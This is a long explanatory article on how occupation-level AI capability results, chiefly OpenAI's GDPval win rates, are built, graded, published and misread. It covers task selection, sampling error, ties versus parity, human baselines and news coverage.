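# How AI developers select, publish and verify occupation-level capability results

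## What an occupation-level result claims

An occupation-level result is a published figure for how well an AI system does work from a named job, such as a lawyer's or a nurse's, or from a set of jobs. The companies that train AI models (developers, or labs) include these figures when they announce new models, alongside scores on exams and coding problems. Each figure comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so people can compare models. Journalists, officials and employers use the figures to judge what AI can do in the workplace, and often to guess how it will affect workers.

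When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that the model matched or exceeded industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark spanning 44 occupations. The earlier GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9%. OpenAI has since published GDPval figures for newer models, but the March claim is convenient to examine because it fits in a sentence and a long paper documents the test behind it.

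### What OpenAI measured

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built the benchmark, which is named after gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work requested, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public, five for each occupation, and calls them the gold subset. Another professional from the same occupation compares the model's deliverable with the human one, both unlabelled, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The 83.0% is the share of these comparisons that the model won or tied.

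This procedure doesn't count occupations or hours, so the 83.0% does not mean that GPT-5.4 matched professionals in 83% of the 44 jobs, or that it can do 83% of an accountant's work. The figure is also an average over very different jobs. In the 2025 results, some occupations had low win rates for every model, while others came close to parity. Because the gold subset has five tasks per occupation, a plain average gives concierges the same weight as software developers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) corrects for this by weighting the results by each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's employment. In the March announcement, OpenAI did not state how many comparisons the 83.0% was based on or who judged them.

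OpenAI says GDPval tests "well-specified knowledge work". The benchmark leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. The model gets one attempt, with the whole context in the prompt, but office work rarely comes with all its context supplied. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to look in the files and how to approach the job, GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

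### Four claims that sound alike

People use occupation-level results to support at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model did a task well, that it can do most of the tasks in a job, that it can replace a worker, and that it has already changed employment.

GDPval tests directly whether a model did a task well, but even its win rate leaves out how bad the losses are. OpenAI asked experts to re-examine tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and rate how severe each failure was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", the label for work that would do harm if someone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis. A buyer would want to know whether a model that loses 17% of its comparisons is producing slightly dull slides or dangerous advice.

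### How O\*NET splits a job into tasks

To claim that a model can do most of a job, researchers need a list of the job's tasks. They usually take it from O\*NET, an occupation database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current release, O\*NET 31.0, holds 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. Each statement briefly describes a duty and is linked to one occupation. Workers supply part of the information. According to *Where can AI be used* (2026), survey respondents receive the tasks already on file for their occupation and rate how important each one is in their current job. O\*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and has a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

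Financial and investment analysts, one of the 44 GDPval occupations, have tasks on both sides of the split. O\*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 26 tasks for them. Several end in a file, such as creating client presentations, drawing charts and valuing securities. Others do not, such as developing client relationships, inspecting a company's facilities and mentoring junior staff. The O\*NET list for lawyers, which West Virginia University's *Example Career* reproduces, is also mixed. It includes drafting leases and contracts as well as selecting jurors and negotiating settlements. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) warns that a task which reads as suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction or exact execution.

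OpenAI had its task writers match their requests to O\*NET tasks. The gold subset has at least one request for 208 of 1,470 tasks, or 14.15%. (The 1,470 are presumably the tasks listed for the 44 occupations, since the whole database has more than twelve times as many.) The 14.15% is a share of the listed tasks, not of the work. O\*NET task statements are representative examples rather than a full inventory, as *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) notes, and a single statement can be very broad. For example, the lawyers' statement about drafting legal documents covers wills, patent applications and mortgages, and one lease is enough to count as a match. The gold subset provides no evidence about whether the model succeeds or fails at the other 86% of tasks.

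A task can also cover less of a job than its title suggests. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) works through a public GDPval task in which the model, in the role of a federal grant manager, has to produce a tool for assessing the risk posed by grant applicants. The task ends when the model hands in the file, so it tests design but not inspecting applicants or keeping records, which begin only when someone uses the tool.

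*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reviews older automation forecasts, which already showed how much the unit of analysis matters. Frey and Osborne scored 702 US occupations as wholes and found that about 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks inside each occupation and found 9 to 14% across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The two studies cover different countries, but most of the argument since has been about the method. Task-level results can mislead too, if a job counts as affected because AI can do something in it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), 93% of 872 occupations contain at least one task that AI could speed up, and 64% contain at least one that AI already carries out, but neither percentage means that AI affects most of the tasks in any job.

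### From tasks to workers and employment

Good deliverables are not enough to replace a worker, because somebody has to check them. Patwardhan and colleagues include this checking in a formula for the time a task takes. An expert gives the task to the model, waits M minutes, spends R minutes reviewing the output and, if it is not good enough, does the task personally in H minutes. If the output is good enough with probability w, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H. On the gold subset, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about a ninetieth of the human's time, and its win rate, used as w, was 39%. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If nobody checked the output, the speedup would be 90 times.

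Replacing 39% with 83%, counting ties as good enough and changing nothing else, raises the gain to about 2.2 times. That would be a big improvement for any office, but the expert would still spend about three hours on a job that used to take just under seven. The estimate may be too high because it ignores the damage from catastrophic mistakes, and too low because it assumes that the expert starts over instead of repairing the model's draft.

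The formula also assumes that someone has already decided what to ask for. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written down". Its example is a lawyer who has to talk to the client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach.

Payroll records and labour surveys can show whether AI has changed employment, but benchmark scores cannot. One reason is that people may not use a capability that exists. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in every major occupational group, the share of tasks that AI could speed up exceeds the share for which people use Anthropic's Claude. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll data on millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement.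 They did find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The pattern weakens when they control for education, and they present it as descriptive, not causal.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used US survey data and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026. These results can both be right, since one study follows headcounts in particular occupations and the other follows unemployment among graduates of all kinds. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment did not differ significantly between firms reporting intensive AI use and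 other firms. None of these findings establishes whether the 83.0% is sound.

### Who publishes the results

Developers such as OpenAI publish results for their own models, often on benchmarks they designed. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis, which has its own version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, run many companies' models through one procedure. Some firms that sell training data to developers also publish tests, including Mercor with its APEX benchmarks and Scale AI with MCP Atlas. Both appear in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 announcement. Academic and non-profit groups build tests as well. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University led the work on TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, including colleagues. These categories overlap, since Scale AI and a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, jointly created the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects.

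### From the task to the headline

A figure like the 83.0% goes through several steps before the public reads it, and each step can introduce errors.

If the chosen tasks lean towards work that ends in a tidy file, the result will overstate how much of the job the model can do. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data, can also distort the result because it may let the model recall an answer instead of working it out. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose tasks stay private. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of professional work, cites APEX as an example, with 400 held-out cases from investment banking, consulting, law and primary care. Models can also find answers online during a test. OpenAI blocked websites that contain the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and used a longer blocklist for GPT-5.4 than before.

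The result also depends on the human baseline, the human work or score with which the model is compared. A weak or outdated baseline skews the result. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 surpassed human performance on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, with a score of 75.0% against 72.4%. But the human score comes from the paper on the original OSWorld, and OSWorld-Verified is a later, corrected version of that test. Human graders may also guess which deliverable came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their graders could have recognised some models by their style.

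A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test, and on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation it spends before answering. On a customer-service test in telecoms, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% with reasoning at or near its maximum and 64.3% with reasoning switched off. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, went from 64.7% to 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified when OpenAI let it see screenshots at their original resolution. For the GDPval comparison, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" effort and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a slightly lower level, so some of the gain may come from the setting. OpenAI also ran its benchmarks in a research environment, whose output may differ slightly from that of the ChatGPT that paying customers use.

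The developer decides which results to publish and where to show them. Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others, so that the published ones do not represent the whole. Placement has a similar but milder effect. The table at the top of the GPT-5.4 announcement lists five benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 leads on all of them. The detailed tables far below include FinanceAgent, a test of work close to a financial analyst's, on which GPT-5.4 scored 56.0% and the older GPT-5.2 scored 59.5%. To its credit, OpenAI published that result, but people who read only the opening will probably miss it.

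The 83.0% is a first-party result, measured by the model's own developer, so a third party should check it. But third-party results do not always measure the same thing. GDPval-AA reports an Elo rating, which, as *One Capability or Many* (2026) explains, comes from head-to-head judgements of model outputs and has no fixed maximum. Such a rating only ranks models against one another, so it cannot confirm that professionals fail to beat the best model 83% of the time. The ranking itself looks fairly solid. *ORQA* (2026), which introduces a separate test of professional knowledge, reports that its ranking agrees closely with GDPval-AA's across eleven models (a rank correlation of 0.92) and with OpenAI's own win rates across five (0.90).

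News coverage is the last stage. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the 83.0% figure correctly in the body of its article and described GDPval as OpenAI's in-house benchmark. In the subheading, however, it called GDPval an "academic benchmark" and wrote that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals "across 44 occupations", without mentioning the comparisons the model lost.

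## Choosing the occupations and the tasks

The developer's choice of occupations, and of which duties to turn into test tasks, determines much of an occupation-level result before any model runs. OpenAI documented these choices for GDPval step by step, so outsiders can see what each step excluded.

### From the whole economy to 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues first selected the US sectors that contributed more than 5% of GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine sectors qualified, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%, and together they make up about three quarters of GDP. This threshold excluded construction, agriculture and restaurants, and none of the 44 final occupations is a teaching job. The researchers explain that their budget could not cover every industry.

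GDPval ranked the occupations in each sector by total wages, which is roughly the number of workers times their average pay, and took the top five that were mainly digital. It assigned each occupation to the one sector that employs most of its members, which led to some odd placements, such as general and operations managers under retail trade and customer service representatives under finance. The total wages needed to make the top five also differ widely between sectors. Fifth place in professional services went to project management specialists, who together earn about $109 billion a year, while concierges were included under real estate with $1.8 billion.

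Still, because the rule uses government statistics, it leaves a developer little room to pick occupations in which its models happen to do well. Deciding what counts as "digital" requires more judgement.

### What counts as digital

To decide which occupations were mainly digital, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task in each occupation's O\*NET list as either "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work". They weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and an occupation passed if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. OpenAI calls the 60% threshold a starting point and says it wanted occupations where AI could have the highest impact on productivity, so this step deliberately favours work that suits AI.

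Counter and rental clerks qualified only narrowly. O\*NET lists 16 tasks for them, and GPT-4o labelled ten as digital, including computing charges, answering telephones and advising customers on the care of merchandise. Those ten carry 63.9% of the weight, above the 60% threshold. Each carries at least 5.7%, so labelling any one of them as manual would have excluded the occupation. Some of the labels are also debatable. GPT-4o labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual, but advising them on how to use it as digital.

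Of the 44 occupations, only the clerks and recreation workers (62.5%) score below 70%, so raising the threshold to 70% would have produced much the same list. The published scores cover only the occupations that passed, so they don't show how many others narrowly missed the threshold.

A bigger problem is that neither option fits talking to people, which GPT-4o mostly counted as digital. Lawyers scored 100% digital, although they select jurors and negotiate settlements, and registered nurses scored 81%. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their measure against an established framework from labour economics and found that occupations with more digital tasks also involve more non-routine thinking and less manual work. This supports the line between desk work and manual work, but it can't show that a "digital" job consists of work that ends in a file, because the framework's non-routine category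 also includes interpersonal work.

### From occupations to tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct outreach and accepted about one applicant in ten. Each had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Most lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Massachusetts General Hospital. They wrote tasks from their own work, so the benchmark probably reflects what experienced staff do more than the routine work of a first-year employee.

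OpenAI's models then screened each draft and flagged tasks that did not fit the occupation, that people would not do mainly on a computer, or that looked like they would take only five minutes. The writers could overrule them. This was the second filter against physical work, after the choice of occupations. Rental clerks passed the first filter even though 36% of their work is not digital, but the second filter keeps that 36% out of the test.

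Each task then went through at least three human reviewers, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided. A final reviewer sent it back for changes until it met the standard.

The second of these reviews probably excludes more work than any other step. If a stranger from the same profession must be able to finish the task using only the prompt and the files, the task can't depend on knowing the client, on software that only one firm uses, or on a phone call to the person who asked for the work. OpenAI lists all three among the things GDPval leaves out.

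In an example on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, the model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and must produce a branded PDF guide to booking the club's on-site accommodation. The prompt includes one document with the booking steps and another with the screenshots. Arranging them clearly and attractively is real work, but someone else has already found out how the booking system works.

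Graders from the relevant occupations rated 89% of the gold-subset tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. Well specified meant that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as the graders would expect in practice. This is evidence that the prompts are realistic as written requests, but much of what professionals act on never reaches them as a written request.

### Giving the model less context

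GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so the complete prompts help. Some of the drop may be due to presentation, because the shorter prompts also lacked detailed formatting instructions.

Patwardhan and colleagues plot the drop in a chart without stating its size in the text. They also warn that they used an earlier version of the gold subset, so the win rates don't match the paper's main results. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect but can't be used to correct the 83.0% for GPT-5.4. It also covers only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and newer models may cope better.

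The test was easier than office work in another respect, because the model still had the reference files, which usually contained the answer. In an office, a colleague may know the answer but not have written it down, or the client may not have decided yet.

### Other ways to choose

Starting from a list of occupations produces breadth. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match the tasks of 43 benchmarks to O\*NET's categories. GDPval's 220 public tasks touched 47.8% of the work domains and 58.5% of the skills. No other benchmark covered more of either, though some have thousands of tasks. Across all 43, the tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, while legal work accounts for 0.3% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to researchers favouring work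 that is easy to specify and check.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from jobs that clients had paid for. They took the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and removed those they could not test in a standard way: work that must be done in person (local photography), work whose results take time to appear (search-engine optimisation) and work that graders could not easily inspect in a web viewer (back-end programming). In the remaining 43 categories they advertised for freelancers and bought samples of past work for $41 each on average. They recruited 358 freelancers, who supplied 550 projects. After cutting more projects, including those that needed human interaction, the researchers had 240, a minority of which they had commissioned or found elsewhere online. The professionals reported that the 240 projects took more than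 6,000 hours and are worth $143,991.

The advantage of using freelance projects is that most of the prices come from real transactions, whereas OpenAI estimated GDPval's task values by multiplying the hours each task takes by the median wage. The freelance projects are also longer, averaging 28.9 hours against 9.5 in GDPval's gold subset, and their length matches a random sample of Upwork jobs.

Freelance projects that a client can order remotely represent a narrow part of employment, which excludes nurses and police supervisors. The freelancers also chose which old projects to sell. Mazeika and colleagues say their filtering shifted the mix only slightly, but that seems to understate the change, since the final set covers just 23 of the 64 categories.

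The Remote Labor Index also includes plenty of design, architecture, audio and video work, because models already did relatively well at the programming, research and writing that fill most other tests. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. A month earlier, the best model on GDPval had won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. The two tests also use different grading methods, so the choice of tasks explains only part of that gap.

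Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject sampling by occupation or share of GDP altogether. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the sectors that can use the strongest models most profitably, so a benchmark should concentrate on those. They picked 11 fields:

- chip design, hardware design and materials science
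- biology and cybersecurity
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- software engineering, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI)

They left out government, real estate and insurance on purpose. Real estate and government are the two largest of GDPval's nine sectors.

For a company deciding whether to pay for the newest model, this choice makes sense. Kan and colleagues also have a point that OpenAI designed GDPval before AI agents were in wide use, and that today's best models need harder tasks to separate them. But their selection rests on a revenue forecast and offers little information about the fields they skipped. Variety within each field may also be limited. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website lists 206 tasks from 14 partner companies, and in nine of the 11 fields a single partner supplied all the tasks.

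For GDPx, Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. These scores are compatible with a good result for lawyers on GDPval, because the legal tasks in GDPx were chosen for being ones that models fail. *OccuBench* (2026) tests AI agents in 100 simulated professional scenarios and uses a similar filter. The researchers prepared tasks at several levels of difficulty and kept the level with the lowest success rate. They also removed tasks that no agent could solve, which raises scores. Filters like these are good for ranking models, but they mean that the score can't be read as the share of a job that a model can do.

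### How little five tasks can show

Patwardhan and colleagues publish a chart of win rates for each of the 44 occupations. In the gold subset, each rate is based on only five tasks.

Suppose a model would win or tie on 60% of all the accounting tasks that OpenAI's method could have produced. The test uses five of them. If the model simply wins or loses each task, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

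√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. The model has about a 35% chance of scoring the correct 60%, a 32% chance of scoring 40% or less, and an 8% chance of a perfect score. If the true rate were 60% in all 44 occupations, luck alone would put three or four of them at 100% and about as many at 20% or below. A journalist could write a convincing article about why AI has mastered the first group and failed at the second, and there would be nothing behind it.

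For its 2025 results, OpenAI had each model do every task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 45 per occupation. If those 45 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 7 points. They are not independent, because they all concern the same five tasks. Repeated attempts and grading reduce the effect of a lucky attempt or an eccentric grader, but they do not correct for five tasks that happen to be easy for the model.

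A rough calculation suggests that, with only five tasks, adding more comparisons per task barely reduces the standard error. The total variance of a single comparison is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If half of it comes from differences between tasks and half from attempts and graders, each half is 0.12. With nine comparisons on each of the five tasks, the standard error is √(0.12/5 + 0.12/45), or about 16 points. With unlimited comparisons per task, it would fall only to √(0.12/5), or about 15.5 points.

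More tasks reduce the error. In the simple win-or-lose case, it is about 9 points with the full set's 30 tasks per occupation and about 3 points for all 220 gold tasks together, so the overall average is much more precise than any single occupation's result. These figures cover only chance in which tasks were drawn. If the selection favours work that ends in a tidy file, all 220 tasks share that bias, and adding more from the same process won't remove it.

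### Signs of a flattering choice

Fully specified prompts are the easiest sign to spot if the developer publishes some of them. A reader can check whether a sample prompt already spells out how to do the task or leaves the model to work that out. GDPval's prompts do spell it out, but OpenAI disclosed this and measured the effect on one model. If a developer publishes neither sample tasks nor a version with less context, readers cannot judge how much the prompts helped.

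The mix of file formats in a test can change a model's average score. The Decoder (2025) reported from a chart in the GDPval paper that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain-text deliverables and 48% on PowerPoint files. At those rates, the same model would score 31% on a test split evenly between the two formats and about 45% on a test with nine PowerPoint tasks for every plain-text one. The format itself may not be the cause, since Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and types of work. GDPval's mix helped Anthropic's model, which led in every format except plain text, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI chose the formats to favor its own models.

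A developer could also raise its score on GDPval by choosing short tasks, because win rates were highest for tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. But in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

Finally, readers should count the occupations to see whether any are missing. GDPval covers five occupations in each of nine sectors except retail trade, which has four, so the total is 44 instead of 45. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the reason is probably harmless. The fourth retail occupation, private detectives and investigators, has only $2.4 billion in total wages, which suggests that the researchers had run out of mainly digital occupations in that sector. An omission matters more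 when a developer drops an occupation that it included in an earlier announcement. If a model averages 60% across 44 occupations and the developer drops the four worst, each at 20%, the average rises to 64%.

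## Comparing with human professionals and grading the work

A slide deck or a care plan has no answer key, so someone has to judge whether the model's version is as good as a professional's. The score therefore depends on the judges and the quality of the professional's version as well as on the model.

### How experts grade GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 comparisons per model on the 220 gold-subset tasks, with three attempts at each task and three graders for each attempt. The professional who wrote each task also produced the human deliverable. The graders saw the request, the reference files and the deliverables, and they explained their choices in writing.

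Comparisons took over an hour on average, which suggests that the graders read the work properly but also makes the method expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues disclose that OpenAI paid its experts at least $40 an hour. At that rate, grading one model would cost at least $79,000 if the experts handled each comparison separately.

Even with that much time, the experts often disagreed. Graders could prefer the model's work, prefer the human's, or call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each pair of verdicts 1 if they matched, 0 if the graders preferred different winners, and 0.5 if only one grader called a tie. On this measure, agreement between experts was 70.8%.

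Whether 70.8% agreement is good depends on how often graders would agree by chance. If a model wins half its comparisons and never ties, two graders who assign verdicts at random in those proportions will agree 50% of the time. If it wins only one in eight, they will agree 78% of the time, because both will usually pick the human. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, and they attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. Some of the effect comes from the higher rate of chance agreement. The 70.8% is an average over strong and weak models, so it is a poor guide to how reliable the verdicts are for any one model.

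Disagreement between graders also pulls scores towards the middle. Suppose every comparison had a correct verdict, ties never occurred and all graders were equally likely to get it wrong. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each grader was wrong about 18% of the time. Scores could range only from 18%, for a model whose work was always worse, to 82%, for one whose work was always better. The real errors can't be spread that evenly, since GPT-4o won only 12.5%. The experts probably agree on the obvious cases and split on the close ones. Even so, a very high score may slightly understate a model's performance and a very low one may overstate it.

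When OpenAI re-examined GPT-5's losses, the second group of experts judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings, so many of the original verdicts are open to dispute. This doesn't justify raising GPT-5's score by the same proportion, because Patwardhan and colleagues describe no second look at the comparisons that GPT-5 won, and some of those would probably have been reversed too.

### Recognising the machine

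To hide which deliverable came from a model, OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames. It left the style and content alone, since changing them would have meant grading something the model had not produced. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which a grader could have learned to recognise after a few tasks.

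Recognizing the model's work could raise or lower a grader's scores. An expert who distrusts AI may mark down anything that looks machine-made, while another may be impressed that a machine could do the task at all. Asking the graders at the end which deliverable they thought was the model's would at least show how often the blinding failed.

AI judges have the same problem. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do professional work, instructs its judge never to infer a model's identity from style, filenames or metadata. The rule is sensible, but the clues are still in the files, and the verdicts alone don't show whether those clues influenced the judge.

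### Why 50% is not parity

OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as successes, so it measures how often the model's work is at least as good as the professional's, which is a reasonable thing for a buyer to want to know. A model that scores 50% with ties included loses more often than it wins, though many readers will take that score to mean the model and the professional are equal.

Take a model that is exactly as good as the professional. It might win 40% of its comparisons, tie 20% and lose 40%, which gives it a score of 60%. In general, if t is the share of ties, two evenly matched competitors each win (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons, and the score for wins or ties is

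(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

Parity is at 50% only if the graders never call a tie.

An appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports the share of clear wins and the combined share of wins and ties for three models, so the shares of ties and losses can be found by subtraction. The last column applies the formula above.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Score at parity |
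|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking was about 10 points above parity, although the 70.9% in the previous headline makes it look 21 points above. It still won far more often than it lost, so OpenAI had good reason to call it the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level" on this test.

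Ties distort comparisons between models more seriously. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of wins or ties rose by 32.1 points, of which 17.8 were additional ties and only 14.3 were clear wins. Ties naturally become somewhat more common as models catch up with the professionals, but a jump from 3% to 21% is large enough that the graders' instructions may also have changed. The announcement offers no explanation. Counting ties with wins can also hide progress. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro was only 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on wins or ties but 10.2 points ahead on clear wins.

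OpenAI also published a third score, labelled "no ties", of 37.1% for GPT-5, 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 67.6% for GPT-5.2 Pro. It did not define the label, but all three figures are within a percentage point of the score from counting each tie as half a win. With that method, parity with the professionals is always 50%, however often graders call a tie, so this score would make a better headline figure.

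OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model won or tied 83.0% of comparisons. It lost the other 17%, so it won more than it lost unless at least 66% were ties. That would be more than three times the highest share of ties in the table, so GPT-5.4 was almost certainly ahead of the human deliverables on this test. If it tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, it won about 62% outright.

Even Patwardhan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, mixed the two scales on their conference poster, which placed several models above a "50% parity line" and gave the top model's score as roughly 74% "wins + ties". TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* defined the win rate as how often the AI did better than an expert, but the 47.6% it gave for Claude included ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, takes its figures from GDPval's public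 leaderboard, which has both measures, and charts the plain win rate by default. A figure from Epoch AI's chart may therefore use a different measure from one in an OpenAI announcement.

A tie doesn't mean that either deliverable was good, because two poor spreadsheets can also tie. *Joules-to-GDP* treats the GDPval experts' work as a useful reference point without assuming that it is free of errors, and cautions that comparing two deliverables can't establish their absolute quality.

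### What a second professional would score

The parity calculation assumes an opponent who is exactly as good as the task writer under the test conditions, but a real colleague might not be. The task writers drew on their own work, so they knew what the client wanted and what a good answer looked like. Another professional with the same skills, working only from the prompt and files as the model does, might lose more often than win. If that person scored 45%, GPT-5.4's 83% would be more impressive than it looks next to 60%. But if some task writers handed in hurried work, the second professional might score 70%, and the model's lead would shrink.

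The main GDPval results do not include such a score, though collecting it would not cost much by the project's standards. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the professional time for a task costs $361 on average, so a second human deliverable for all 220 tasks would cost about $79,000 at median wages. Experts as experienced as OpenAI's would charge more, and the graders would also need to be paid, but the total would be of the same order of magnitude as the cost of having experts grade a single model.

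*Joules-to-GDP* uses two human references for each task, one from an expert working alone and one from an expert using AI. It treats the unaided expert's work as the main reference because the other depends on which AI tool the expert used. These references don't show how one unaided professional would score against another.

OpenAI also selected its professionals for their experience, so a typical accountant or nurse might well lose to them more than half the time. A model's score against this group therefore probably understates how it would do against an ordinary employee, at least on tasks that include all the necessary context.

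### The first GDPval results

In September 2025, a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, ahead of GPT-5 at 38.8% and OpenAI's older o3 at 34.1%. OpenAI attributed Claude's lead mainly to the look of its documents and slides, and said that GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

The scores by file format fit this account. On plain text, Claude's win rate was 14% and GPT-5's was 22%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude scored 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, where GPT-5 scored 36%. The Decoder suggested that graders reward neat layout even when the content is no better. That is plausible, although a model's habits of style are also easiest to spot in text. Preferring good layout isn't necessarily a mistake, because appearance matters to a manager who has to present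 the slides, though not to someone who only needs one number from a spreadsheet.

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons into categories. Factual errors accounted for a failure in only 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables and 2.7% of Claude's, compared with 5.4% and 3.8% for missing content and 5.1% and 2.6% for broken formatting. The models may rarely have got facts wrong, or the graders may have missed some of the errors. Graders can spot a missing section or a garbled table at a glance, but finding a wrong figure in a financial model can mean rebuilding part of it, and they spent far less time on a deliverable than its author had.

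BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, which appears to reprint a report by the technology site TechCrunch, gave Claude 49%, GPT-5 40.6% and GPT-4o 13.7%, each one to two points above OpenAI's figures. The version of the paper that Patwardhan and colleagues released at the launch already had 47.6% for Claude, so the 49% did not come from there. A typing error is unlikely to have raised all three numbers by similar amounts. Journalists may have received results from an earlier round of grading, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's launch post confirms this.

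In the launch version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote directly after the 47.6% figure that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks". OpenAI's launch post and a later version of the paper use "just under half". The original wording was probably a mistake, perhaps left over from a draft with higher scores.

### Weak human comparisons

GDPval's professionals at least had the same files as the model and enough time to use them. Other comparisons have put people at a disadvantage. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue that many claims of "super-human" performance need better documentation of the human baseline, and they propose a checklist for reporting it. In the later version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues disclose more than most, including that people and models worked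 through different interfaces and that OpenAI occasionally paid bonuses for faster work, subject to quality checks.

Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) compared AI with doctors on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors and AI systems started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built around OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, and 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. The 21 doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. Microsoft publicly described its system as more than four times as accurate as a group of experienced physicians.

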